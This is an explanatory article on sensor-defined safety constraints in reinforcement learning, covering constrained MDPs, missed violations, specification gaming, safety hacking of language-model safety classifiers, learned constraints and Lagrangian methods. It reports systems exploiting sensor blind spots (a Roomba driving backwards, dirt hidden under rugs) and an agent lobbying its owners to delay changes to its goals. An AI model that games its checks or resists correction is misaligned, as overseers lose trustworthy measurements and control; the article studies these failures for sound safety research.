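# Safety constraints defined by a sensor and the behavior they are meant to prevent

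## What it means to constrain a system through a sensor

A safety constraint on a learning system limits what the system may do while it pursues its task. For instance, a delivery robot must not hit people, and a chatbot must not explain how to make a nerve agent. A computer cannot enforce such a limit as people state it, so engineers tie the limit to a number that a device or program can produce, such as a bumper switch's reading, a speed, or a text classifier's score. The system then learns to keep that number within bounds, sometimes while still doing what the limit was meant to prevent.

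A hobbyist connected a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, hoping it would learn to get around without bumping into things. The scoring scheme rewarded speed and penalized hits on the bumper sensors. The robot learned to drive backwards, because "there are no bumpers on the back". *Specification Gaming Examples*, a list of systems that satisfied an objective as written but not as intended, includes this anecdote, and its only source is a tweet by a user named Custard Smingleigh. There is no paper or data, but the setup is plausible and simple enough to show all the parts of the problem.

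The *state* is the situation of the robot and the room at a given moment, including the robot's position and speed and any obstacles in its way. The *sensor* is the bumper, which responds to only one small part of that state, pressure on the front edge. Its output, pressed or not pressed, is the *constraint signal*. The *cost* is the total number of presses in one run of the robot (an *episode*), and the *budget* is the highest cost the designers allow. The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose its actions, in this case the neural network. The *intended constraint* is the one the hobbyist had in mind, which covers both ends of the robot but isn't contained in any part of the machine.

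The hobbyist deducted points for bumper hits from the same score that rewarded speed, rather than setting a separate limit on hits, so enough speed could in principle offset a collision. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error under safety limits, usually measure safety violations separately from performance.

### The constrained Markov decision process

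One reason for the separation is convenience. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) gives the example of a heating controller: it is easier to require a comfortable temperature and then minimize energy use than to write one formula that prices discomfort in units of energy. The standard way to write down a problem of this kind is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks, take from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. At each step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. It receives a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ and incurs a cost $c(s_t,a_t)$, and the world moves to a new state with some probability. The problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

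$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

The solution is the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost is at or below the budget $d$. The policies that meet this limit form the feasible set. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

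Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe when its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25. A policy with zero cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 200 in the tenth would pass, because its average cost is 20. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) call this kind of constraint soft in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. It becomes hard when the limit equals the lowest cost any episode could have, which is usually zero.

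*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common formulations. Some are stricter than a limit on expected total cost, such as a limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, or one that must hold at every step with probability one. The limit on expected total cost remains one of the most popular, partly because cost then has the same mathematical form as reward, so a single learning procedure can handle both. Lagrangian training relies on this, using a multiplier that converts cost into units of reward.

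### Missed violations and false alarms

The sensor passes some of the things the Roomba could do in a room, and the designers accept some of them. With a perfect sensor, these two sets of behavior would be the same.

Real sensors make two kinds of error. When the robot reverses into a chair leg, the sensor passes behavior that the designers rule out, which is a *missed violation*. When the front edge brushes a hanging curtain and the switch closes, the sensor flags behavior that nobody minds, which is a *false alarm*. The same distinction applies to text. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) defines one set of outputs that are truly safe and another of outputs that score above a safety model's threshold. Outputs that score above the threshold but are not truly safe are the missed violations.

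Suppose each step counts as either one violation or none, and ignore discounting. Then for any episode

$$\text{true cost} \;=\; \text{measured cost} \;+\; \text{missed violations} \;-\; \text{false alarms}.$$

Training receives only the measured cost. For a Roomba that always reverses, that figure is zero however much furniture it hits.

Optimization changes the ratio between the two kinds of error, because in most tasks where people impose a constraint, the forbidden behavior increases reward. Tomilin and colleagues compare two training methods on a task in which a simple robot collects goals in an arena with hazards. PPO, a standard method that ignores cost, produced a policy that went straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals in the episode they show. CRPO, which switches to reducing cost whenever the estimated cost is over budget, produced a policy that went around most of the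 hazards and reached 31, so the shortcuts gained about two goals. Across all eight tasks and three difficulty levels, PPO's policies stayed within budget only about 12 percent of the time.

When the sensor misses a violation, the policy gets the extra reward from the shortcut without using any of its budget. A false alarm uses up budget and brings no extra reward, so training steers the policy away from the acceptable behavior that triggered it. Training therefore tends to make the policy trigger fewer false alarms and commit more violations that the sensor misses.

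When the budget for detected violations is strictly zero, the optimizer looks for the highest-reward behavior among everything the sensor passes. This includes acceptable behavior and violations the sensor misses. The optimizer will therefore choose a missed violation if it finds one that earns more than any acceptable behavior. The rarity of such violations affects how long the search takes, but not which behavior earns the most.

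A policy can exploit a sensor's error only if the error depends on what the policy does. If a Roomba had bumpers all round and each missed one collision in ten at random, the policy could not choose which collisions went unrecorded. On average, 25 recorded collisions would mean about 28 actual ones, and the designers could allow for this by lowering the limit on recorded collisions. A missing rear bumper is worse because the Roomba records no collisions while driving backwards, and a policy can learn to drive backwards.

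Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) add in *Specification gaming* that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss, so a small error in the specification can matter more as algorithms improve.

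### Where such constraints are in use

Most research on constrained learning takes place in simulation. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is now the most widely used benchmark for safe robot control, and CRAX is a faster successor with some new tasks. Together they cover most of what researchers train robots to avoid.

| Cost type | What adds cost in CRAX | Counterpart in Safety-Gymnasium |
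|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Hitting a solid obstacle, or entering a danger zone (more cost for going deeper) | Pillars, danger zones, fragile vases, moving objects |
| Velocity | Moving faster than a speed limit | Speed constraints on walking and running robots |
| Height | Rising above a limit, as under a low ceiling (more cost for rising higher) | None |
| Contact | Touching the ground with a leg that must stay raised | None |
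| Boundary | Leaving the permitted region | Walls that the robot must not cross |

How a constraint counts violations also affects behavior. In a CRAX task where a robot walks along a path dotted with danger zones, a violation counts more the farther a foot goes into a zone. In another, the robot pushes a block toward a goal, and only the robot's own contact with hazards counts, so the block can pass through them freely.

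That last rule would be a serious gap in a warehouse, where people care about the goods as well as the robot. It isn't a gap in the benchmark because the designers define a violation as whatever adds cost. The simulator also has the exact position of every object. For most of these tasks, the sensor therefore passes exactly the behavior the designers accept, by construction, so a low cost on the benchmark is poor evidence about sensors that make mistakes.

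Contact detection in CRAX has at least one gap. CRAX includes a two-part robot arm that must reach a target without touching hazards, but the simulation checks for contact only at separate points along the arm, so a thin stretch between two points could cross the edge of a hazard without penalty. Learning systems have exploited similar gaps before. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes simulated creatures, from 2013 work by Cheney and colleagues, that pushed into the floor between two time steps, when the simulator wasn't checking for collisions. They gained free energy from the resulting repelling force.

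Constraints also apply while a system is still learning. Trial and error involves trying bad actions, and a budget on the finished policy is a poor guide to how much damage they did during training. Such damage is unacceptable for planetary rovers or medical treatment, and Wachi, Shen and Sui connect these uses with formulations that limit the cost at every step, including during training. However, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026) report in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that existing algorithms often violate their constraints significantly during training. A total doesn't distinguish many brief lapses from one long one, so *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* proposes a measure based on the longest unbroken run of costly steps. This measure still depends on the sensor, so an unsafe step that the sensor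 misses doesn't lengthen the run.

With language models, the sensor is often another model. Llama Guard from Meta and ShieldGemma from Google are classifiers that label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. In the setup that Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto study, a language model generates several candidate responses to the same prompt. A safety model scores each one, and the program discards those below a threshold. A second model, trained to predict quality, ranks the rest, and the user gets the top one. The policy need not change, because the optimization consists of choosing among samples. The structure is still the same as in a physical system, with quality as the reward and the safety score as the constraint signal. An unsafe response that the safety model lets through is a missed violation.

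Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, points to a similar arrangement in biology, where a program designs new sequences and an automated classifier scores them for toxicity or the ability to cause disease. Osei ran no experiment on this. The worry is that a program searching hard for sequences that pass the screen can find some that pass but are unsafe.

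### Gaming a constraint and gaming a reward

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Many of their examples concern the reward. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over instead of stacking it.

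The list that includes the Roomba also includes an apparently similar robot, which Peter Vamplew described in 2004. It earned reward for staying on a track and could turn left, turn right or move forward. When it reached a curve, it went back along the straight section by alternating left and right turns, as it had learned to do. Both robots ended up in reverse, but Vamplew's robot gamed its reward and failed at its intended task of following the track, whereas the Roomba did its task of moving around quickly but failed on the side condition.

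(By the letter of the hobbyist's scheme the Roomba gamed a reward too, since bumper hits were deductions from a single score. It belongs with the constraints because of the job the bumper had: it was there to rule something out.)

Osei's experiment shows how easily a reward based on a sensor can go wrong. A simulated cleaning robot moves on a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. It can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. The sensor counts squares that don't look dirty. Osei first wrote two policies by hand, one that always covers dirt and one that always delivers it to the bin, and ran both on 20 layouts. Their average sensor readings barely differed, at 24.0 and 23.9 respectively. Osei then trained a network on the sensor's reading. The network covered two patches of dirt, delivered none, and finished with a reading of 23.

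When a system games its reward, the intended result is missing, and usually somebody wants that result. If a robot sweeps dirt under a rug instead of cleaning the room, for example, anyone who lifts the rug can see the dirt. When a system games a constraint, it still produces the intended result, which may be excellent. The reward is high because the work got done, the measured cost is low, and neither number reflects the harm. The person who ordered the work may therefore have no reason to look for it.

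An optimizer keeps pushing the reward signal upward because more reward is always better, but it only has to keep a constraint signal within its budget. Once the constraint signal is within budget, the policy gains nothing by lowering it further, and if forbidden behavior earns reward, training will tend to use whatever budget remains.

An agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still game its reward, as Singha (2026) points out in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*. A constraint can also fail to rule out behavior it was meant to prevent, even when the reward describes the task perfectly. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto use the term *safety hacking* for selecting an output that passes the learned safety check but breaks the intended constraint. They distinguish it from ordinary reward hacking because errors in the safety check determine which outputs are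 available to be selected by reward.

### What the guarantees cover

Ji and colleagues describe constrained policy optimization, a well-known training method, as the first general-purpose algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning with a guarantee that each update nearly satisfies the constraint. That guarantee is a theorem about the inequality above, in which the cost is whatever function the designers supplied. Singha notes that the method assumes the constraints are correctly specified, and makes the same assumption in order to study flawed rewards.

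A stricter formulation of the constraint doesn't fix a mismatch between what the sensor detects and the behavior the constraint is meant to prevent. Each of the seven formulations that Wachi, Shen and Sui describe starts from a cost function or a set of unsafe states that someone has already specified. The strictest requires the cost to stay within its limit at every step with probability one. If the cost counts only front-bumper hits, a Roomba that always reverses meets this requirement even when it backs into things.

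Part of the trouble is that "safe" has more than one meaning in the field. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists several definitions. Under one, people label states as safe or unsafe, and an agent is safe if it never reaches an unsafe state. Under another, an agent is safe if it acts, reasons and generalizes in line with what people want. The theorems use the first definition, but the hobbyist with the Roomba wanted a robot that was safe in the second sense.

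Making the constraint match the behavior it is meant to prevent would require a cost function that captures what people want, and often nobody has one. Liu and colleagues give the example of a car merging onto a highway, where the room it must leave depends on traffic, speed and weather. A small gap that is fine in slow, dense traffic on a clear day is dangerous at high speed in bad weather. An experienced driver adjusts without thinking, but a rule with one fixed distance will raise false alarms in the traffic jam or miss violations in the rain, and may well do both.

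## Writing the constraint: from a forbidden behavior to a signal

An engineer writing a rule for the merging car must decide what the program will measure, how much each violation counts, how to add the violations up, and whether the rule lists what the car must not do or what it may do. These decisions largely determine which violations the constraint will miss.

### What to measure

A constraint can attach its cost to a state, an event or an action. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the set of simulated robot tasks that Safety-Gymnasium later extended, attaches costs to both states and events. Its hazards are circles on the floor that add cost at every step the robot spends inside them, and its vases add cost when the robot touches or moves them (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

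A state constraint covers every route into the state. A robot inside a danger zone incurs the cost whether it drove in, slid in or was pushed by another robot. Wachi and colleagues consider such constraints well suited to robots in hazardous places such as disaster sites. They work less well for lasting damage. If the costly state is "the vase is broken", a robot that breaks the vase at step 10 of 1,000 incurs the cost for 990 steps, and one that breaks it at step 990 incurs it for 10, though the damage is the same. Counting the event of breaking instead gives a cost of one in both cases.

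Actions are the easiest to measure because the program issues the commands itself. It needs no camera or bumper, and it can block a forbidden command before anything moves. But a ban on an action covers only that action, so a robot waiter that may not use its "drop" command can still drop what it carries by tilting the tray.

Some researchers would measure reversibility instead, and call an agent safe if it can always return to where it was. Ray and colleagues reject this as a general definition because it rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones.

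Sometimes there is nothing suitable to measure. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, contrasts breaking a vase with manipulating people. Engineers can build a sensor that detects a broken vase and triggers a penalty. Nobody can build one that gives a clear signal of unwanted manipulation, such as an agent lobbying its owners to delay a change to its goals. This is partly because the same sentence can be honest advice in one conversation and manipulation in another. Holtman does imagine a video system that detects when a robot physically restrains someone on the way to the control terminal, but it would catch only that one crude form of manipulation.

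Holtman's own proposal does not need such a sensor. It adds a term to the agent's reward that keeps the expected total the same when the agent's goals are changed, so the agent has much less reason to interfere. In one simulated car factory, the agent then stopped lobbying, but in a more complicated version it still lobbied at some settings.

### A flag or a graded cost

The simplest cost is a flag, which is 1 if the agent shows the forbidden behavior at that step and 0 otherwise. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis et al., 2021) recommends flags because people can understand their limits. A flag's average over many steps is the fraction of steps on which the behavior occurs, so a designer who wants a video game character to stand in lava at most 1 percent of the time can set the limit to 0.01. With a cost on an arbitrary scale, the designer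 may first have to train a policy without constraints to find the range of the costs. Subtracting a flag from 1 turns a rule against a behavior into a rule that requires it.

The trouble with a flag is that it gives no warning. It stays at 0 until the robot is already in the hazard. He, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *AutoCost*, set the budget to zero on Safety Gym tasks and found that two standard training methods still produced policies with some violations, even after learning had levelled off. They then tried a cost for every step that brought the robot closer to a hazard:

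$$c_t=\max(d_{t-1}-d_t,\;0),$$

where $d_t$ is the distance to the nearest hazard at step $t$. Constrained policy optimization quickly reached zero violations with this cost, but its reward suffered. The other method, PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier, came close to zero and still did the task satisfactorily.

Most of what this cost penalizes is harmless, since approaching a hazard isn't the same as entering it. In effect, the designers deliberately add false alarms and accept lower reward to get fewer violations of the original flag.

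A small change to the formula for a graded cost can make it ineffective. When He and colleagues dropped the "max", so that moving away from a hazard earned a negative cost, neither method reached zero violations. This is because, without discounting, the intermediate distances cancel and the costs over an episode add up to $d_0-d_T$, the starting distance minus the final distance. A robot could drive through a hazard, finish farther away than it began, and still have a negative total cost.

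He and colleagues eventually used a search program to design an extra cost. It started with 50 small neural networks, each of which computed a cost from the robot's distance sensors. The program trained policies with each network, kept the best tenth of the networks and varied them at random. The best network in effect put a margin around each hazard. Adding its cost to the original flag brought both methods to zero violations on the task used in the search and on several new ones, at some loss of reward. With a four-legged robot, only the Lagrangian method succeeded, because the other never learned to do anything useful. The search scored every candidate by the original flag, so a cost found this way can make a policy obey the flag more reliably but can't correct for what the flag misses.

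### A limit per step or a total per episode

Ray and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps with a cost budget of 25, and counted each step with any unsafe contact as a cost of 1. They argue that equal sums of costs typically correspond to equal amounts of risk. Under this rule, a robot that brushes against obstacles 25 times, for one step each, incurs the same total cost as one that drives into a danger zone and stays there for 25 steps.

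| | 25 scattered contacts | One 25-step stay |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 25 | 25 |
| Separate incidents | 25 | 1 |
| Longest unbroken run | 1 | 25 |
| Longest run as a share of the episode | 0.001 | 0.025 |

Both robots are within budget, with the same total. Which one did more harm depends on the hazard. If the obstacles are people, the first robot hit people 25 times. If the danger zone is a fire, the robot that stayed in it has probably burned, while 25 separate instants at its edge might have done no damage. Training a policy on the total doesn't favor either behavior.

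*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* scores the training process using the longest unbroken run of steps that incur a cost in each episode. It divides the length of that run by the length of the episode, takes the highest result in each batch, and averages these results over each third of training, sometimes using only the worst batches.

The score separated two methods that looked alike by cost rate alone. On a task where the agent tries to get close to the center of a forbidden circle, constrained policy optimization and WCSAC, a method that gives extra weight to the highest-cost outcomes, both had violations on 11 percent of steps over all of training. In the last third of training, their scores were 0.20 and 0.50 respectively, so WCSAC's longest violations took up about half an episode. Yet WCSAC's finished policy had an average cost of 0.01, against 8.28 for the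 other method and a limit of 5. Comparing only the finished policies would therefore make WCSAC look safer and miss its long violations during training, which matter little in a simulator but a great deal on a real robot.

A low score can also be misleading, so the longest run is useful only alongside the total. A third method, TRPO with a Lagrangian multiplier, went straight through the forbidden region. Its score in the last third was 0.19, the best of the five methods tested, because the straight path was short, but its final cost was 9, well over the limit.

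For some hazards people care most about whether a violation happens at all. The chance of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a small enough budget also limits the chance. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this into the cost. In an episode with steps numbered from 0 to $T$, each unsafe step costs $1-\frac{\delta}{T+1}$ and each safe step costs $-\frac{\delta}{T+1}$, where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of a violation. If $N$ steps are unsafe, the total comes to

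$$N\Big(1-\frac{\delta}{T+1}\Big)-(T+1-N)\frac{\delta}{T+1}=N-\delta .$$

Therefore, if the expected total cost is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$, and so is the probability of any unsafe step. Discounting loosens the guarantee slightly. The negative costs are harmless here because they can offset at most $\delta$ of positive cost over the whole episode.

This method is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose a robot enters a danger zone in one episode out of 1,000 and stays for 25 steps. The chance of a violation is 0.001, well under a limit of 0.01, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.025, so the robot fails the test. A budget of 25 is too loose, because it allows a violation in every episode.

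A limit at every step prevents the policy from saving up its budget for one long violation. The limit can also change from step to step, which Wachi and colleagues recommend for cases like a car passing through different speed zones. But a high reading at one step can't be offset by low readings at others. With a strict limit, a single false alarm therefore counts as a failure, and an unreliable sensor may leave no policy that both satisfies the constraint and does the job. If the budget is zero and costs can't be negative, a limit on the total is equivalent to a limit at every step, because the total is zero only if the cost of every step is zero.

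### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

Hazard zones are a forbidden list, and the boundary tasks in CRAX, where the robot must stay inside a region, amount to a permitted one. A forbidden list allows anything the designers didn't think of, so its omissions cause missed violations, whereas a permitted list blocks anything they didn't think of, so its omissions cause false alarms.

Nobody can list every poisonous substance a kitchen robot should avoid, but anyone can list 200 safe ingredients it may use. A robot restricted to the permitted list won't poison the family with something its designers had never heard of. However, it also won't use a safe vegetable they forgot, and someone has to keep adding to the list. This can make a permitted list too restrictive for a robot that must cope with unfamiliar surroundings.

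A permitted list still needs a good sensor. If the robot recognizes ingredients by their labels, it will accept a jar of cleaning fluid mislabeled as a permitted ingredient. Permitted ingredients can also be harmful in the wrong amount or combination, so an entry such as "salt" needs its own conditions.

### Closing the loopholes in a small grid

Osei's cleaning robot, which learned to hide dirt under rugs, is a test of the forbidden list under the best conditions. In each 40-step episode, the robot can move in four directions, vacuum or lay a rug. Vacuuming picks up dirt, or drops it in the bin if the robot is at the bin, and the robot can carry only one patch at a time. Four of the 25 squares start dirty and the sensor doesn't count the bin's square, so its reading starts at 20 and can reach 24.

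The robot can raise the reading by covering dirt, or by picking it up and never delivering it. Osei put both on the list, with a cost of 1 each time the robot covers dirt and a cost of 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Training subtracted twice this cost from the reward, which came from changes in the sensor's reading and a small bonus for moving toward the next target.

| | Trained on the sensor alone | Trained with the cost |
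|---|---|---|
| Final sensor reading | 23 | 23 |
| Patches delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Patches covered | 2 | 0 |

Because the readings are identical, they show none of the improvement. Osei also proves that in this grid the cost measures exactly how far the rise in the sensor's reading is from the number of deliveries. Let *proxy* be the rise in the reading over an episode, *true* the number of deliveries, and *cost* the total cost. Each patch of dirt has one of four possible outcomes by the end of the episode.

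| Fate of the patch | Proxy | True | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Covered with a rug | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Picked up but not delivered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the proxy figure equals the other two added together. Adding up the rows for all four patches gives

$$\text{proxy}=\text{true}+\text{cost}$$

for any policy and any episode. (Osei's proof leaves out the untouched patches, which do no harm because they add zero to both sides.) The proof needs the rule that the robot carries one patch at a time. If it could end an episode holding two, the reading would be off by two but the cost would be only 1.

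So if a program keeps the robot's cost from exceeding $K$, the number of deliveries in every episode is at least the rise in the reading minus $K$. Osei didn't train a robot with this hard cap. The cap also wouldn't make the robot deliver anything, because a robot that stands still for 40 steps satisfies the equation with zero deliveries, zero cost and no rise in the reading.

The experiment is weaker than the proof. Osei writes that the constrained policy abandoned no dirt, but its reported cost was 1 with no covering, so it must have ended the episode holding a patch. The baseline's figures are also slightly inconsistent, since a reading of 23 means a rise of 3 but Osei's check of the equation uses a rise of 2.

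More seriously, the penalty wasn't the only difference between the two robots. The constrained robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations by a hand-written policy that always delivers. In an earlier version, a bug overwrote these demonstrations during training, and deliveries fell back toward the baseline's level. That suggests the penalty alone wouldn't have taught the robot to deliver.

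The equation also holds only if the list is complete. Suppose the robot could smear dirt until it matched the floor. Each smeared patch would raise the reading by 1 without adding to the deliveries or the cost, so the equation would fail and the penalty would not discourage smearing. The list would also be incomplete if the robot could block the sensor's camera.

The cost also has to be computed from the true state of the room. Assigning a cost to covering dirt requires information about the dirt under the rug, which the sensor can't detect. A simulator has this information, but in a real room, a device that could track each patch of dirt could also count deliveries directly, and nobody would need the cheap sensor. Finally, the robot trained and ran on one fixed layout, so the experiment doesn't show that the improvement would carry over to another room.

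### The nearest unblocked strategy

Outside a small grid, a list of forbidden loopholes may never be complete. Writers on AI alignment call this the problem of the *nearest unblocked strategy*. An optimizer settles on a behavior because it scores well. If the designers forbid it, the next-best option is often a very similar behavior just outside the ban, since whatever made the first one score well probably makes similar ones score well too. The designers then forbid that behavior, and the process repeats.

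The argument has three preconditions:

- The system searches for whatever achieves a result. If it merely repeated a fixed habit, blocking the habit could be enough.
- The domain is too rich for anyone to list all the neighbors of the forbidden behavior. In tic-tac-toe, a ban on the center square is complete, because no other square is almost the center. In chemistry, a ban on heroin leaves an unknown number of drugs with much the same effect.
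- The designers can't give the system a complete account of what they value in that domain. Chess is rich, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its designers don't need to patch its idea of a good result.

Osei's grid does not meet the richness condition. It has only 25 squares and six actions, so a person can find every way to make dirt disappear, which is why the list could be complete.

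Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat used to design fleets for a naval wargame, faced bans of this kind in the early 1980s. The rules required each fleet to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko suggested using warships as the tenders, so they could trade places with damaged ships at the front. The organizers changed the rules for 1982 so that the swap was no longer instantaneous. By Lenat's account, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. In one of the new designs, a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

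One reply is that the system should learn from the patches instead of obeying them one at a time. For example, a cleaning robot might break a white vase, then a blue one, then a red one, and each time its owners might forbid breaking vases of that color. A system that looks for what these bans have in common could conclude that it shouldn't break vases. Some generalization is unavoidable anyway, because even the ban on white vases has to apply in every room and every kind of light.

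This is plausible for vases, since "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colors and learning methods tend to favor simple rules. But the simple rule is sometimes wrong. If people reward a robot by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may fit the examples better than the complicated goal they intended. It's also unclear how far a system can generalize. Nobody has shown that one could get from bans on breaking dishes to a rule against locking up children.

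### The case for constraints

Ray and colleagues argued in 2019 that constraints are a natural way to state safety requirements. Safety engineers in other fields already work this way, identifying the circumstances that lead to harm and keeping the system away from them. A requirement also usually has a threshold below which reducing the measured value further no longer makes the system usefully safer, and a budget can express that threshold.

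The alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward, which requires choosing the penalty's size. Ray and colleagues point out that a designer can't work out the right size from the safety requirement before training. The agent ignores the hazard if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it's too large.

Roy and colleagues measured how hard it is to choose the penalties. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 percent of the time, staying out of lava 99 percent of the time, and keeping some energy in reserve 99 percent of the time. They tried seven penalty sizes for each rule, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. With the marker rule alone, the agent followed the rule at every penalty size. With the lava rule added, only two of the 49 combinations produced an agent that followed both rules and did the task well. With all three rules,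 none of the 343 combinations did. A constrained method adjusts the penalties automatically during training, so the designer only has to state the three percentages.

Ray and colleagues also address the objection that constraints are "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it", since a designer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward function. They answer that programs can learn cost functions from human data, as they can reward functions. They conjecture, without an experiment, that a learned cost will carry over between tasks better than a learned reward, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

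The argument about penalties is convincing, and the grid search supports it, but it concerns how to weigh a cost that already measures the right thing. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the framework allows cost functions of any form, which can again lead to unforeseen behavior. When a rule carries over to a new task, so do its sensor's blind spots, and the new task may reward the robot more for exploiting them.

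### Learning the constraint from demonstrations

If people can follow a rule but can't write it down, a program may be able to infer it from their behavior. Liu and colleagues call this *inverse constrained reinforcement learning* and define it as using records of what experts do to infer the implicit constraints they respect.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a common procedure. The reward is known, and the program alternates between two steps. It trains a policy $\hat\pi$ to get as much reward as possible under its current guess at the constraint. It then looks for the cost function that best separates this policy from the expert's policy $\pi_E$:

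$$\hat c=\arg\max_{c}\;\big[J(\hat\pi,c)-J(\pi_E,c)\big],$$

where $J(\pi,c)$ is the cost that policy $\pi$ accumulates under $c$. In other words, states that the learner visits and the expert avoids become costly. The program retrains the policy with the new cost and continues until it can no longer tell the two apart.

This method could work for the Roomba where the bumper failed. Suppose a careful person steers the robot around a furnished room by remote control, always forwards, while the network learns to race around backwards. Backward travel is the obvious difference between the two ways of driving, so the program penalizes it without needing a rear sensor.

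When a driver gives up reward, that choice is evidence of a constraint, but the program can detect it only if the reward is known. If the robot were slower in reverse, speed alone would explain the driver's habit. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that when neither the reward nor the constraint is known, many combinations of the two can account for the same demonstrations.

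Even if the program knows the reward, several constraints could fit the driver's demonstrations. The driver may have been following the rule "never reverse", "never reverse fast" or "never reverse near furniture". In a crowded room, all three predict much the same driving. Their predictions differ clearly only in a room with open floor, where the program has no demonstrations.

Researchers usually look for the smallest set of constraints that best explains the data. With 30 candidate constraints there are more than a billion possible sets, and *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) calls the exact search intractable and points to greedy methods, which build an approximate answer one choice at a time. Preferring a small set means treating everything the demonstrations don't rule out as acceptable, so this approach, like a forbidden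 list, tends to miss violations. A program that allowed only what the driver had done would be using a permitted list, and would not enter any unfamiliar corner.

Constraints learned from expert demonstrations can be wrong because experts make mistakes. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) presents a method that learns a limit on total cost, and suggests that if the demonstrations are poor, the method would find a different constraint under which they look optimal. For example, if a person driving a robot took a needless detour around a rug, the robot would learn that rugs are forbidden.

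The recordings also limit which rules the program can learn. If the Roomba's log holds only its wheel speeds and front-bumper hits, the program can learn "never reverse" or "never reverse fast", but not "never reverse near furniture", even if that was the driver's rule, because the log doesn't record where the furniture is.

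## Enforcing the constraint during training and operation

Engineers can write a constraint by hand or infer it from a careful driver's behavior, but they then need a method that makes the policy obey it. The Lagrangian method changes the score used to train the policy. Constrained policy optimization limits each training update, and a shield replaces individual actions while the system is running. All three methods rely on the constraint signal being correct.

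### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method turns the constraint into a penalty and lets training find the size of the penalty. The policy trains to maximize

$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,J_c(\pi),$$

where $J_r$ is its expected total reward, $J_c$ is its expected total cost, and the multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost in units of reward. After each batch of episodes, the program compares the measured cost with the budget $d$ and changes the price:

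$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_c-d)\big).$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the price moves. Suppose the multiplier is 0.5, the step size is 0.05, the measured cost is 40 and the budget is 25. The policy is 15 over budget, so the new multiplier is $0.5+0.05\times15=1.25$. A shortcut that gains one unit of reward and adds one unit of cost was worth taking at the old price, but it isn't at the new one. If the policy responds by cutting its cost to 20, the next update lowers the multiplier to 1.00. Over many updates, the price should settle where the cost stays at 25, or fall to zero if the policy has no use for the whole budget. (Osei's cleaning robot had a fixed price of 2, which someone had to choose.)

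In practice the cost often swings above and below the budget, because the multiplier is a running sum of past excesses and takes time to come down. A variant called PID Lagrangian, modeled on industrial controllers, adds two terms to this sum, one proportional to the current excess and the other to any rise in cost since the last update. The multiplier therefore jumps as soon as the cost starts to climb.

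*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) notes that methods like this one eventually produce a safe policy but guarantee nothing about the policies used during training. Even the guarantee about the final policy needs extra assumptions. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) reports that, for one early version, the proof that training ends within budget assumes, among other things, that every policy where training could get stuck is itself within budget.

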